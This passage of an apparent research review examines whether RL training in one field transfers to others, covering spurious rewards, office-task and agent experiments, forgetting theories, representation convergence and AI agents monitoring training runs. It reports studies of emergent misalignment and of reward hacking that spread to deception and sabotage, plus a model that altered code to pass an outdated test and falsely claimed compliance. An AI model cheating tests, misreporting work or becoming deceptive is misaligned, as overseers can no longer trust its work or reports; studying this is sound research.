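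Leakage doesn't seem to be the full explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that MinervaMath was one of the two tests whose scores changed most under spurious rewards. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it could complete only 0.4% of them. Prompt format also affects the result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to it, so the baseline can shift substantially. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without the template.

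The third explanation is that strong models benefit because fewer of their attempts are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that this isn't enough either. They trained two saved copies of OLMo 2 on the same written answers with the same random rewards. One copy was from the end of pretraining, and the other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. The later copy still gained more. The test problems were newly generated, so leaked answers can't explain the whole gain.

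In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model had no maths problems to practise on and no useful feedback, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

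These results weaken the evidence for transfer into maths in particular. Cheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, which are closely related to the one that improved with random rewards. If random rewards can raise a model's maths score by 21 points, a similar rise after training on tables or science doesn't show that those subjects taught it maths. The results are less relevant to transfer from maths to planning or conversation, because most of the random-reward studies tested only maths.

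### Controls for a sound transfer experiment

An experiment that trains a model in one field and tests it in others needs five controls to rule out these explanations:

- Several base models, from more than one developer. Testing two sizes of Qwen, as Cheng and colleagues did, can't show whether an effect is peculiar to Qwen. Even models with equal scores can respond very differently. Mao and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo 2 that both started at 3.5% on the same arithmetic test. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one copy and 55% from the other.
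- Repeated training runs, with the average and spread reported. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, Mao and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best run, but by only 4.5 points on average. A researcher who ran the experiment once could have found a huge effect or none.
- A format-only control. The researchers should train another copy on the same problems, reward it only for giving answers in the right form, and subtract its gains in other fields from those of the main copy. A further copy with random rewards would show how much the model improves without any feedback on its reasoning. The base model should also get the prompt that suits it best.
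- Clean tests. Newly generated problems, such as those in Reasoning Gym, are the safest choice. For subjects like law or medicine, where a program can't easily generate good questions, researchers can use questions written after the model's training data ends and check whether the model can complete them from a fragment.
- Absolute as well as relative gains for every test. A relative gain exaggerates small improvements from a low base, as with CoQA. An absolute gain can understate improvements near the top of the scale, where a rise from 90% to 95% is only five points but halves the number of errors. Publishing the score before and after training lets readers calculate both.

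## Experiments on whether working habits and conduct carry over

When models are trained in maths or logic, their gains in other subjects have often been small or hard to interpret. But training could also give a model working habits, such as checking its results, that could help in any field. Researchers have looked for this effect in several recent experiments on agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. Other experiments have shown that training on a narrow set of bad examples can worsen a model's general conduct.

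### Office tasks and software engineering

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

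The tasks covered documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management, and often required several of these at once. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and up to 100,000 tokens. A program then checked the resulting files against a list of criteria.

The original model almost never completed such a task, so the team first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. RL on the same tasks followed, with partial credit for each criterion met. A companion paper on the same model, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, gives further results:

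| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks left out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The Toolathlon gain is less interesting than the results on the two programming tests. It is fairly near transfer, because Surge modelled its training tasks on Toolathlon and reused some of the benchmark's tools.

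### Four proposed habits

Ritchie and colleagues argue that long tasks in any field require the same four habits, and that the office tasks strengthened them. They illustrate each with tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed:

- Forming the right goal. One task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to store views. The original model divided clicks by store views, noticed that the rates came out above 100%, and carried on. The trained model divided store views by clicks.
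- Building an accurate picture of the situation. The original model discarded the figures it needed from a workbook because the cells contained formulas. The trained model reopened the file to read the calculated values.
- Keeping to the goal. A programming task required the model to preserve certain characters at the end of a line. The original model's code did this until an outdated test failed, and it then changed the code to satisfy the test. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date.
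- Verifying the result. After reorganising some code, the original model checked only that the new functions were in place. The trained model also searched for code that still called the old ones.

These examples come from 103 tasks that only the trained model solved. Claude Opus 4.8 traced each of the original model's failures back to the earliest mistake, and the researchers checked its reports before using any as examples. This selection favours the researchers' explanation, since the trained model's attempt is always the successful one. A fairer check would include tasks that only the original model solved. SWE-Bench Pro seems to have had about 35 of these, because the trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had not, but its score rose by the equivalent of only 42.

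The team also measured behaviour on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which avoids this selection:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that only look up information, per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines of code added, on average | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts in which a passing test preceded further edits | 5.9% | 12.9% |

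The number of attempts that ran a formal test nearly doubled, which is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed on programming tasks. But it doesn't show that the change caused the higher score. About 260 more attempts included a test, while only 42 more tasks succeeded. The drop in added lines is also hard to interpret, because a few very long attempts could have inflated the original average.

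### Other explanations for the programming gain

Ritchie and colleagues call the causal link between long tasks and the programming gain a hypothesis. They trained the model once and give no error bars. The gain is probably too large to be luck in which tasks the model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split of 77 tasks to 35 would occur far less than once in 1,000 comparisons. However, these counts may come from a different evaluation than the scores, because they include 12 newly solved office tasks, while a score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means only 11 were solved. A second training run could also give a quite different result, as the experiments with random rewards showed for maths.

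The experiment also had no control trained on short tasks, so it can't show that length or complexity mattered. And the team didn't train a copy on an equal amount of software engineering, the obvious alternative to the office tasks, so the two can't be compared.

Imitation of Kimi K2.6 may account for some of the gain. Kimi is a general model that had very likely learned to program and run tests, so its office attempts could have passed on careful habits that it had learned partly from code. If so, the habits would have started in software engineering and returned there through office work. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of imitation and RL. Testing a copy that had only imitated Kimi would have helped separate them.

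The companion paper also describes a reward for effort that the main paper leaves out. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for things such as calling tools, finishing normally and using more than three different tools. For example, an attempt that met one criterion in ten would normally earn 0.10, but could earn 0.40 by doing all of these. Part of what carried over may therefore be a tendency to keep trying and hand something in. This reward probably isn't the whole explanation, because it didn't directly encourage testing or careful goals.

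Finally, the training tasks were closer to programming than "office work" suggests. According to Mehta and colleagues, they included work in a command-line terminal, which agents also use to inspect and test code. To show transfer from office work alone, researchers would have to remove those tasks and repeat the training.

### Results from other agent experiments

An earlier Surge experiment avoids the problem of imitation. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used RL to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. The model's average Toolathlon score over three evaluations rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. It also became more reliable, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three evaluations, up from 10. The team credits the gains to the quality, diversity and realism of the simulated company,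 but it didn't train on a less realistic version for comparison. Surge sells such environments, so it has an interest in this explanation.

Independent experiments with smaller models found much less transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in one of five environments, such as a web shop or a simulated household, and tested them in the others. On average, scores rose by 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger in the training environment, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other environments.

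Some individual results look like habits carrying over. The larger model's score in the web shop rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after it trained on answering questions with a search engine. Before that training, it tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, but afterwards it searched for the important details.

Bad habits could carry over too. BabyAI, a simple grid world, lists the available actions at every step. After training on BabyAI, the larger model's web-shop score fell to 10.3, and Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on the list. But the same training raised the smaller model's web-shop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so this explanation can't be complete. Xi and colleagues also found that trained agents often failed because they were overconfident and didn't check their work, so RL on agent tasks doesn't reliably teach verification.

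Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, mostly found losses. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in four environments, using three random seeds for each. ALFWorld is a simulated household, WebShop an online shop, SciWorld a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban a puzzle about pushing boxes. These are success rates for a version that had first learned from examples in three of the four environments:

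| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, but they fell least after training in SciWorld or Sokoban. Realism can't explain the difference, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, while ALFWorld, which lowered scores more, imitates household tasks. This is evidence against Surge's emphasis on realism, although Liu and colleagues used a far smaller model.

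They propose that environments preserve an agent's other skills better when they show it more information and require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, and the measure of planning, average steps per attempt, is nearly the same for the best environment and the worst (43.5 in SciWorld and 42.0 in ALFWorld).

Liu and colleagues therefore tested the role of information directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training. After WebShop training with the added text, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without it, and also did better in Sokoban and SciWorld. The effect was much smaller with other training environments. Written reasoning mattered more. When the team turned it off during both training and testing, the model trained in ALFWorld scored 1.0% in WebShop instead of 30.5%, but still did well in ALFWorld.

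The closest thing to the control missing from the office experiment comes from Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*. They generated tasks in which an agent must use information from one service to act in another, such as choosing a restaurant based on a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. Starting from the same Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, they trained one copy on tasks within single services and another on tasks across services:

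| Measure | Before RL | Single-service training | Cross-service training |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 8.5% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepPlanning (shopping under constraints) | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Claw-Eval (general assistant work) | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Correct reuse of earlier results | 8.3% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| All goals and constraints met together | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

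Cross-service training did better on every measure, which supports the idea that the structure of a task affects what carries over. However, the evidence is modest. The lead on DeepPlanning probably amounts to a single task, and the model had already scored 11.5% on τ²-bench before the initial supervised stage. All the tests involve using tools on a user's behalf, so they don't measure transfer to programming. Yu and colleagues also found that success rose by 16 points when familiar services appeared in new combinations, compared with 28 points on combinations the model had trained on.

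### Games as training for reasoning

Games can test for transfer between less similar tasks, since Snake contains no algebra or office work. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects to train a model with 7 billion weights that handles both images and text. The model got better at Atari games it had never played and at questions that combine images with reasoning, including maths questions. Training on both games worked better than training on either one alone.

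A model can also win a game through tricks that are useless elsewhere. *STRATAGEM* (2026) points out that ordinary self-play rewards these tricks as much as reusable reasoning, because the model plays against itself and learns only from who won. Its method gives extra reward to attempts whose reasoning seems abstract and independent of the game. The trained model improved in maths, general reasoning and programming, with the largest gains in competition maths.

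Gains in maths after game training need the same controls as gains after training on any other subject, especially since *Play to Generalize* used a model related to the Qwen model that had improved when trained with random rewards. *SPIRAL* (2025), another study of self-play, partly controlled for answer format by giving the untrained model worked examples during testing.

### Emergent misalignment

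Narrow training can also change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on examples that answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of safety training, which makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because these questions were harmless.

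According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore can't explain it. The effect plausibly depends on what the answer implies about the assistant, since giving flawed code to a student who asked to see it is helpful, but giving it to a user who expected working software is harmful.

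In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Its researchers showed a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that it could pass by using those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work in other situations. As in the insecure-code experiment, the effect depended on whether someone had permitted the behaviour. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

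This remedy has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews a study that used the same kind of instruction in settings without emergent misalignment. Two of six models became more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour the instruction was meant to prevent. Another study it reviews found that three remedies reduced misalignment, but particular contexts, including entirely harmless prompts, could still trigger some.

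### Replications and disputed measurements

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites studies that found it in models of different families and sizes, even when training was limited to the narrowest possible LoRA adapter. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently across random seeds in only two of 12 open models. The affected models were mostly among the largest. Both findings can be true if narrow training can produce the effect in many models but does so reliably in only a few.

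Small details of the training data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment and then seemed to remove it with only a few good examples, but the length of the answers explained most of this quick recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could make the model misaligned and realign it repeatedly.

Misalignment is also hard to measure, because another AI model usually judges whether an answer is misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that changing the judge or threshold can substantially shift the measured rate for the same answers. A model that has simply become less capable may also give answers that look misaligned. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and reports coherence and ability alongside eight kinds of misconduct. A rate such as 20%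 is best read as specific to the model, questions and judge used.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varied greatly between questions put to the same model. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training. This suggests that the outcome depends on associations the model already had as well as on the new examples.

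### Habits compared with subject knowledge

General ways of behaving, whether useful or harmful, may transfer more widely than knowledge of a subject. The subject matter of the training data doesn't easily explain the results of the office and insecure-code experiments. The model learned nothing from the office tasks about the repositories it later repaired. The educational examples also contained insecure code, but they didn't make the models hostile. By contrast, models in the GURU experiments improved little at logic puzzles unless they had trained on logic.

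The evidence on conduct is better controlled than the evidence on working habits, because Betley and colleagues varied the apparent purpose of the code and Surge varied nothing comparable. Working habits are easier to score, because a program can check whether software works. Neither set of evidence shows that broad transfer is usual. Most agents that Xi and colleagues trained gained only a few points elsewhere, and most of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication did not become consistently misaligned.

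Model size may matter in both cases. Surge's two models were far larger than those in the other agent experiments, and the misalignment in the replication appeared mostly in the largest models. A larger model may have more behaviors that training can bring out. But Surge also used different tasks and training methods, so researchers would have to train small and large models on the same tasks to tell whether size matters.

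Working habits and conduct also overlap. In one office task, the original Qwen model broke a rule about which courses a student could take, then claimed that every course complied. The false claim is a matter of honesty as well as competence, and better checking would have prevented it. Surge reported no tests of the trained model's conduct outside such tasks. Surge could train one copy of the model with graders that inspect the finished work and another with graders that accept the model's claim of success. Testing both copies on programming and on honesty would show whether careful work and honest conduct carry over together.

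## Explanations of why skills transfer or interfere

The same maths training improved one model's planning and worsened another's, so a good theory has to explain both transfer and interference. The most detailed theory so far concerns how training changes the strategies a model chooses. Other studies measure how far training moves a model from its starting point, or examine whether different models come to represent the world in the same way.

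### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* treats every answer as the result of two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying the algebra or searching through every case, and then carries it out:

P(strategy and answer | question) = P(strategy | question) × P(answer | question, strategy)

RL on maths makes the strategies that work on maths problems more likely. The paper's main theorem describes how this affects a target question that the model has not practised. For each strategy z:

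new P(z | target) ∝ old P(z | target) × product over practised questions i of [new P(z | i) / old P(z | i)]^cᵢ

Each strategy's old probability on the target question is multiplied by one factor for each practised question. That factor is the strategy's new probability on the practised question divided by its old one, raised to the power c. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent c measures the overlap between the target and the practised question by comparing the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them. It is 1 for identical questions and 0 for unrelated ones, and it can be negative.

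Suppose a model chooses between two strategies with equal probability on both a practised question and a target. Training on the practised question shifts the probabilities there to 90% and 10%, and the overlap is 0.5. On the target, the first strategy's weight becomes 0.5 × (0.9/0.5)^0.5 = 0.67 and the second's becomes 0.5 × (0.1/0.5)^0.5 = 0.22, which rescale to probabilities of 75% and 25%. The model's chance of choosing correctly on the target rises from 50% to 75% if the first strategy is correct there, and falls to 25% if the second is.

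Similarity between two tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that practice on one will help with the other. With an overlap of 1, the target would move to 90% for the first strategy and 10% for the second, so performance would fall even further on a target that needs the second. Training on varied questions can reduce the damage. For example, a second practised question that had the same overlap but moved the opposite way would exactly cancel the effect of the first.

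The theorem also covers training that continues until the probabilities settle, with a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model. On the target, the model then keeps only the strategies with the most overall support from the practised questions, in their original proportions to each other. Suppose a model starts at 50%, 30% and 20% on strategies A, B and C, and either A or B solves the practised question. The model ends at 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. It gets slightly better at a target that requires B but can no longer solve one that requires C. Models with different starting preferences can therefore move in opposite directions after the same training, as Qwen and Gemma did.

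### What the theorem assumes

The theorem simplifies by assuming that all questions share a fixed list of strategies and that the starting model gives each strategy some probability. Training can therefore make a strategy more common but can't add a new one. The theorem also assumes that training changes how the model uses its representation of a question, but not the representation itself. The practised questions must be unrelated to one another, although according to the paper the analysis extends to a weaker condition.

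To predict scores as well as choices of strategy, the paper also assumes that practising a strategy on the training questions does not help a model carry it out on the target. This leaves out much of what people usually mean by transfer. For example, if a model learned to calculate more accurately in maths and then made fewer errors in physics, the theory would not account for the improvement.

The paper claims only that its theory agrees qualitatively with its test results. Without measured overlaps, the theory can explain almost any pattern of gains and losses after the fact. A stronger test would be to estimate the overlaps and the starting preferences before training, and then predict which scores will rise.

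### Evidence from the models' solutions

As the theory would predict, Qwen used an average of 0.58 fewer distinct strategies per question after maths training (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). To count strategies, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna describe the method in each answer, then group the descriptions without information about which model had written each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the results.

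On one programming problem, eight of the base model's 16 answers used binary search, six compared every pair, and two sorted positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

The trained model also used some strategies absent from the base model's 16 answers. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would show how many "new" strategies turn up by chance alone.

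Results on some individual questions fit the theory well. One question asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which is quick to compute if the program sorts the list first. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on maths and code together, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The same training raised the number of successes on another programming problem from zero to 74.

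Other losses look less like a change of strategy. In one tool-use test, the base model correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. The maths-trained model could still make the request, but instead of stopping there it invented further steps in the exchange and repeated the call, which counted as a failure. In another test, the trained model accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first, although the text it was given dated one of them to the 1840s. It is hard to see how losing a strategy would explain that error.

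### Why RL may forget less than imitation

The theory also offers a reason why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often causes more forgetting than RL. RL rewards any strategy that works, while SFT teaches only the strategies in the example answers. Suppose that, in the earlier case with strategies A, B and C, the example answers use only A. SFT would eventually make the model use A every time. The success rate on a target task that needs B would then fall from 30% to zero, whereas under RL it would rise to 37.5%.

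Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should do less damage when the teacher's strategies resemble the student's. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths solutions, written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths, while Qwen got worse on ten and improved on four. These results are consistent with the prediction, but two student models are too few to establish it.

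Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting more directly. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they tried dozens of training settings and compared RL and SFT models that performed equally well on the new task. RL left older skills nearly unchanged, while SFT substantially weakened them, especially when the new task was maths.

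They found that forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task had drifted from those of the starting model:

drift = average over new-task questions of the sum over answers of p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is an answer's probability before training and p is its probability afterwards. This is the forward KL divergence, with the starting model as the teacher. If training moves the probabilities of two answers from 50/50 to 90/10, the drift is 0.51. A developer can calculate the drift without testing any of the old skills.

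Full RL runs on language models take a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also used a small network that recognised clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits and counted any digit of the right parity as correct, so any even digit was an acceptable answer to an image of a 4. Drift on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The figure for the language models was 71%.

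The researchers also used the small network to test whether RL itself protects old skills. They worked out which correct labels would require the least drift and trained the network to imitate those. It forgot even less than it did with RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, which it was already fairly likely to produce. A further experiment on the science questions supports this. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL, while adding wrong answers from another model to the SFT data did not help much. The same reasoning could explain why students trained by on-policy distillation kept more of their other abilities than students trained by SFT.

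The two theories make different predictions about RL with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. *RL's Razor* proves, for a simplified case, that RL still reaches the correct solution nearest to the starting model, which in the example would be 62.5% A and 37.5% B. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the model would instead collapse onto the working strategy it used most at first, leaving only A. RL would then cause forgetting much as SFT does. The experiments in *RL's Razor* used no such penalty and found little forgetting, but the collapse might appear only in longer runs.

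Low drift also can't explain why training in one field improves another. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why drift on a new task damages old skills, or whether it does so in frontier models.

### Measurements of internal change

Another approach is to look at how training changes a model's internal activity. Huan and colleagues gave the same questions to a model before and after maths training, reduced the activity at each layer to two coordinates by principal component analysis, and averaged the coordinates over all layers. The shift is the distance between the averages before and after training. The last column gives the average score on the four non-reasoning tests, which was 45.7 before training:

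| Training | Shift on maths | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RL preserves a model's general abilities because it disturbs the internal representations less. RL did produce the smallest shift in every column of their table. But on non-reasoning tasks, the RL model shifted almost as much (36.9) as the SFT model trained on long reasoning (38.2), and only the SFT model got worse. The SFT model trained on short solutions shifted three times as far as the one trained on long reasoning but lost less ability. The size of the shift therefore doesn't predict how much ability a model loses, even if some of the SFT losses come from answers that the grader couldn't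 read.

Other measurements also suggest that the size of a model's internal changes only partly explains the harm to its existing skills. In the small network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, changes in internal activity accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting, and changes in the weights for 34% to 58%. Bai and colleagues found that RL and SFT altered a comparable share of a model's weights, but SFT upset the balance of its skills much more. The harm may depend more on how much the internal changes affect the model's answers.

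Changes in the output look more informative. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the drift from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on short solutions. The RL model's score barely changed, while the SFT model's fell from 69.2 to 41.4. Huan and colleagues also counted the tokens in an answer whose rank among the model's preferred next tokens had changed. When the models were asked to write a resignation email, the count was 14 after RL and 158 after SFT. The affected tokens in the SFT answer included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of the maths solutions the model had imitated. The SFT model seems to have carried a habit of maths reasoning into a task that didn't need it. However, the counts are not a fair comparison, because an answer with more reasoning has more tokens that can change.

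### The hypothesis that representations converge

Transfer would be easier to explain if different skills drew on the same internal model of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on such a model, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall, with images and text as different shadows of the same reality.

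"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, so general models should end up more alike. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together in time end up with this measure of similarity:

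similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

In this idealised world the probabilities are the same for images and for text, so both networks learn the same similarities. Real networks can learn from text alone that some colours are more alike than others, and the similarities they learn resemble both those learned from images and those people perceive. But the argument doesn't hold when an image and its description contain different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech.

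"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that image's caption. It then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. An average of two matches out of ten gives a score of 0.2, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly to one another.

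### Criticism of the convergence evidence

The choice of measure can make models appear to converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise simply because a model has more numbers in each representation. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which tends to raise the scores of deeper models because they have more layers to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the scores 200 times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

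The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

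Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the nearest neighbours agree in detail. Among only 1,024 images, the closest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable only if the list of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

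Some of this fall is inevitable. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, ten neighbours in a huge collection cover a much smaller region than ten in a small one, so the test becomes stricter. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data held up under the same test, so strictness alone can't explain the result.

Researchers also disagree about whether better models are still becoming more alike. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the trend again when they used images with more informative captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with these captions and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Shortening the better captions to a tenth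 of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. But this study also used only about a thousand images at a time, so it supports the trend but doesn't show that models agree in fine detail.

The quality of the captions can also distort comparisons between models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats each caption as an incomplete observation of a scene and corrects for the resulting noise, which changes the ranking of models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a statistical match between two models doesn't establish that either one represents reality, because both could be tracking something that merely correlates with reality.

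### Why similar representations are not evidence of transfer

Huh and colleagues infer from their hypothesis that training on images should help a language model, and training on text should help a vision model. Researchers have to test this prediction about transfer by changing the training data. The scaling experiments that found interference between text and images provide more direct but less encouraging evidence.

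Two networks trained separately can have very similar representations although neither has learned anything from the other's data. Koepke and colleagues also cite studies from 2025 in which models behaved alike despite having different internal representations. Most transfer experiments train maths skills, but Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between a language model's similarity to vision models and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Similarity did correlate with scores on tests of factual knowledge.

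Even within one network, a shared representation can make interference worse. In the strategy theory, the overlap c measures how similarly a model represents two questions. When the target question needed the strategy that training had discouraged, raising c from 0.5 to 1 lowered the model's chance of choosing that strategy from 25% to 10%.

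## What developers disclose about AI watching over training

Outsiders can study transfer by training their own models, but they can't see how much a frontier developer relies on AI to run its training. In February 2026 the best evidence was a product announcement. Since then OpenAI has published internal statistics, and the evaluation organisation METR has spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. Agents now seem to do much of the routine monitoring of training runs. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up the development of new models.

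### What an agent does during a training run

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a fault that goes unnoticed overnight wastes a lot of computing power. Like an engineer, an agent watching the run reads error messages from the machines and graphs of quantities such as prediction error or average reward at each step.

Suppose the prediction error has been falling smoothly and jumps at step 40,000. The agent might check whether the latest batch of text was corrupted, then look through the machine logs and find that one chip had started to return impossible values. It could write a short report proposing to remove that machine and restart from the weights saved at step 39,500, which a person could then approve. A developer could instead let the agent restart the run by itself and report afterwards.

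A company could call either arrangement AI monitoring, although the two leave people with very different amounts of control. Simple alarms, which alert an engineer when a curve crosses a limit, are much older than agents. Agents mainly add the ability to diagnose the fault and sometimes repair it.

### What Codex did for GPT-5.3-Codex

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave examples from training, testing and launch. During training, Codex monitored and debugged the run and proposed fixes. During testing, a researcher wanted to know how much work the new model got done per turn, so GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to count things like clarifying questions and unhappy replies, ran them over all the session logs, and wrote up the result. Around the launch, engineers used Codex to find bugs in how their software presented information to the model, and GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted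 the number of chips serving users as traffic rose and fell.

Only the first of these examples concerns watching over training. The analysis of session logs could have influenced later training, but managing servers for a finished model doesn't change its weights.

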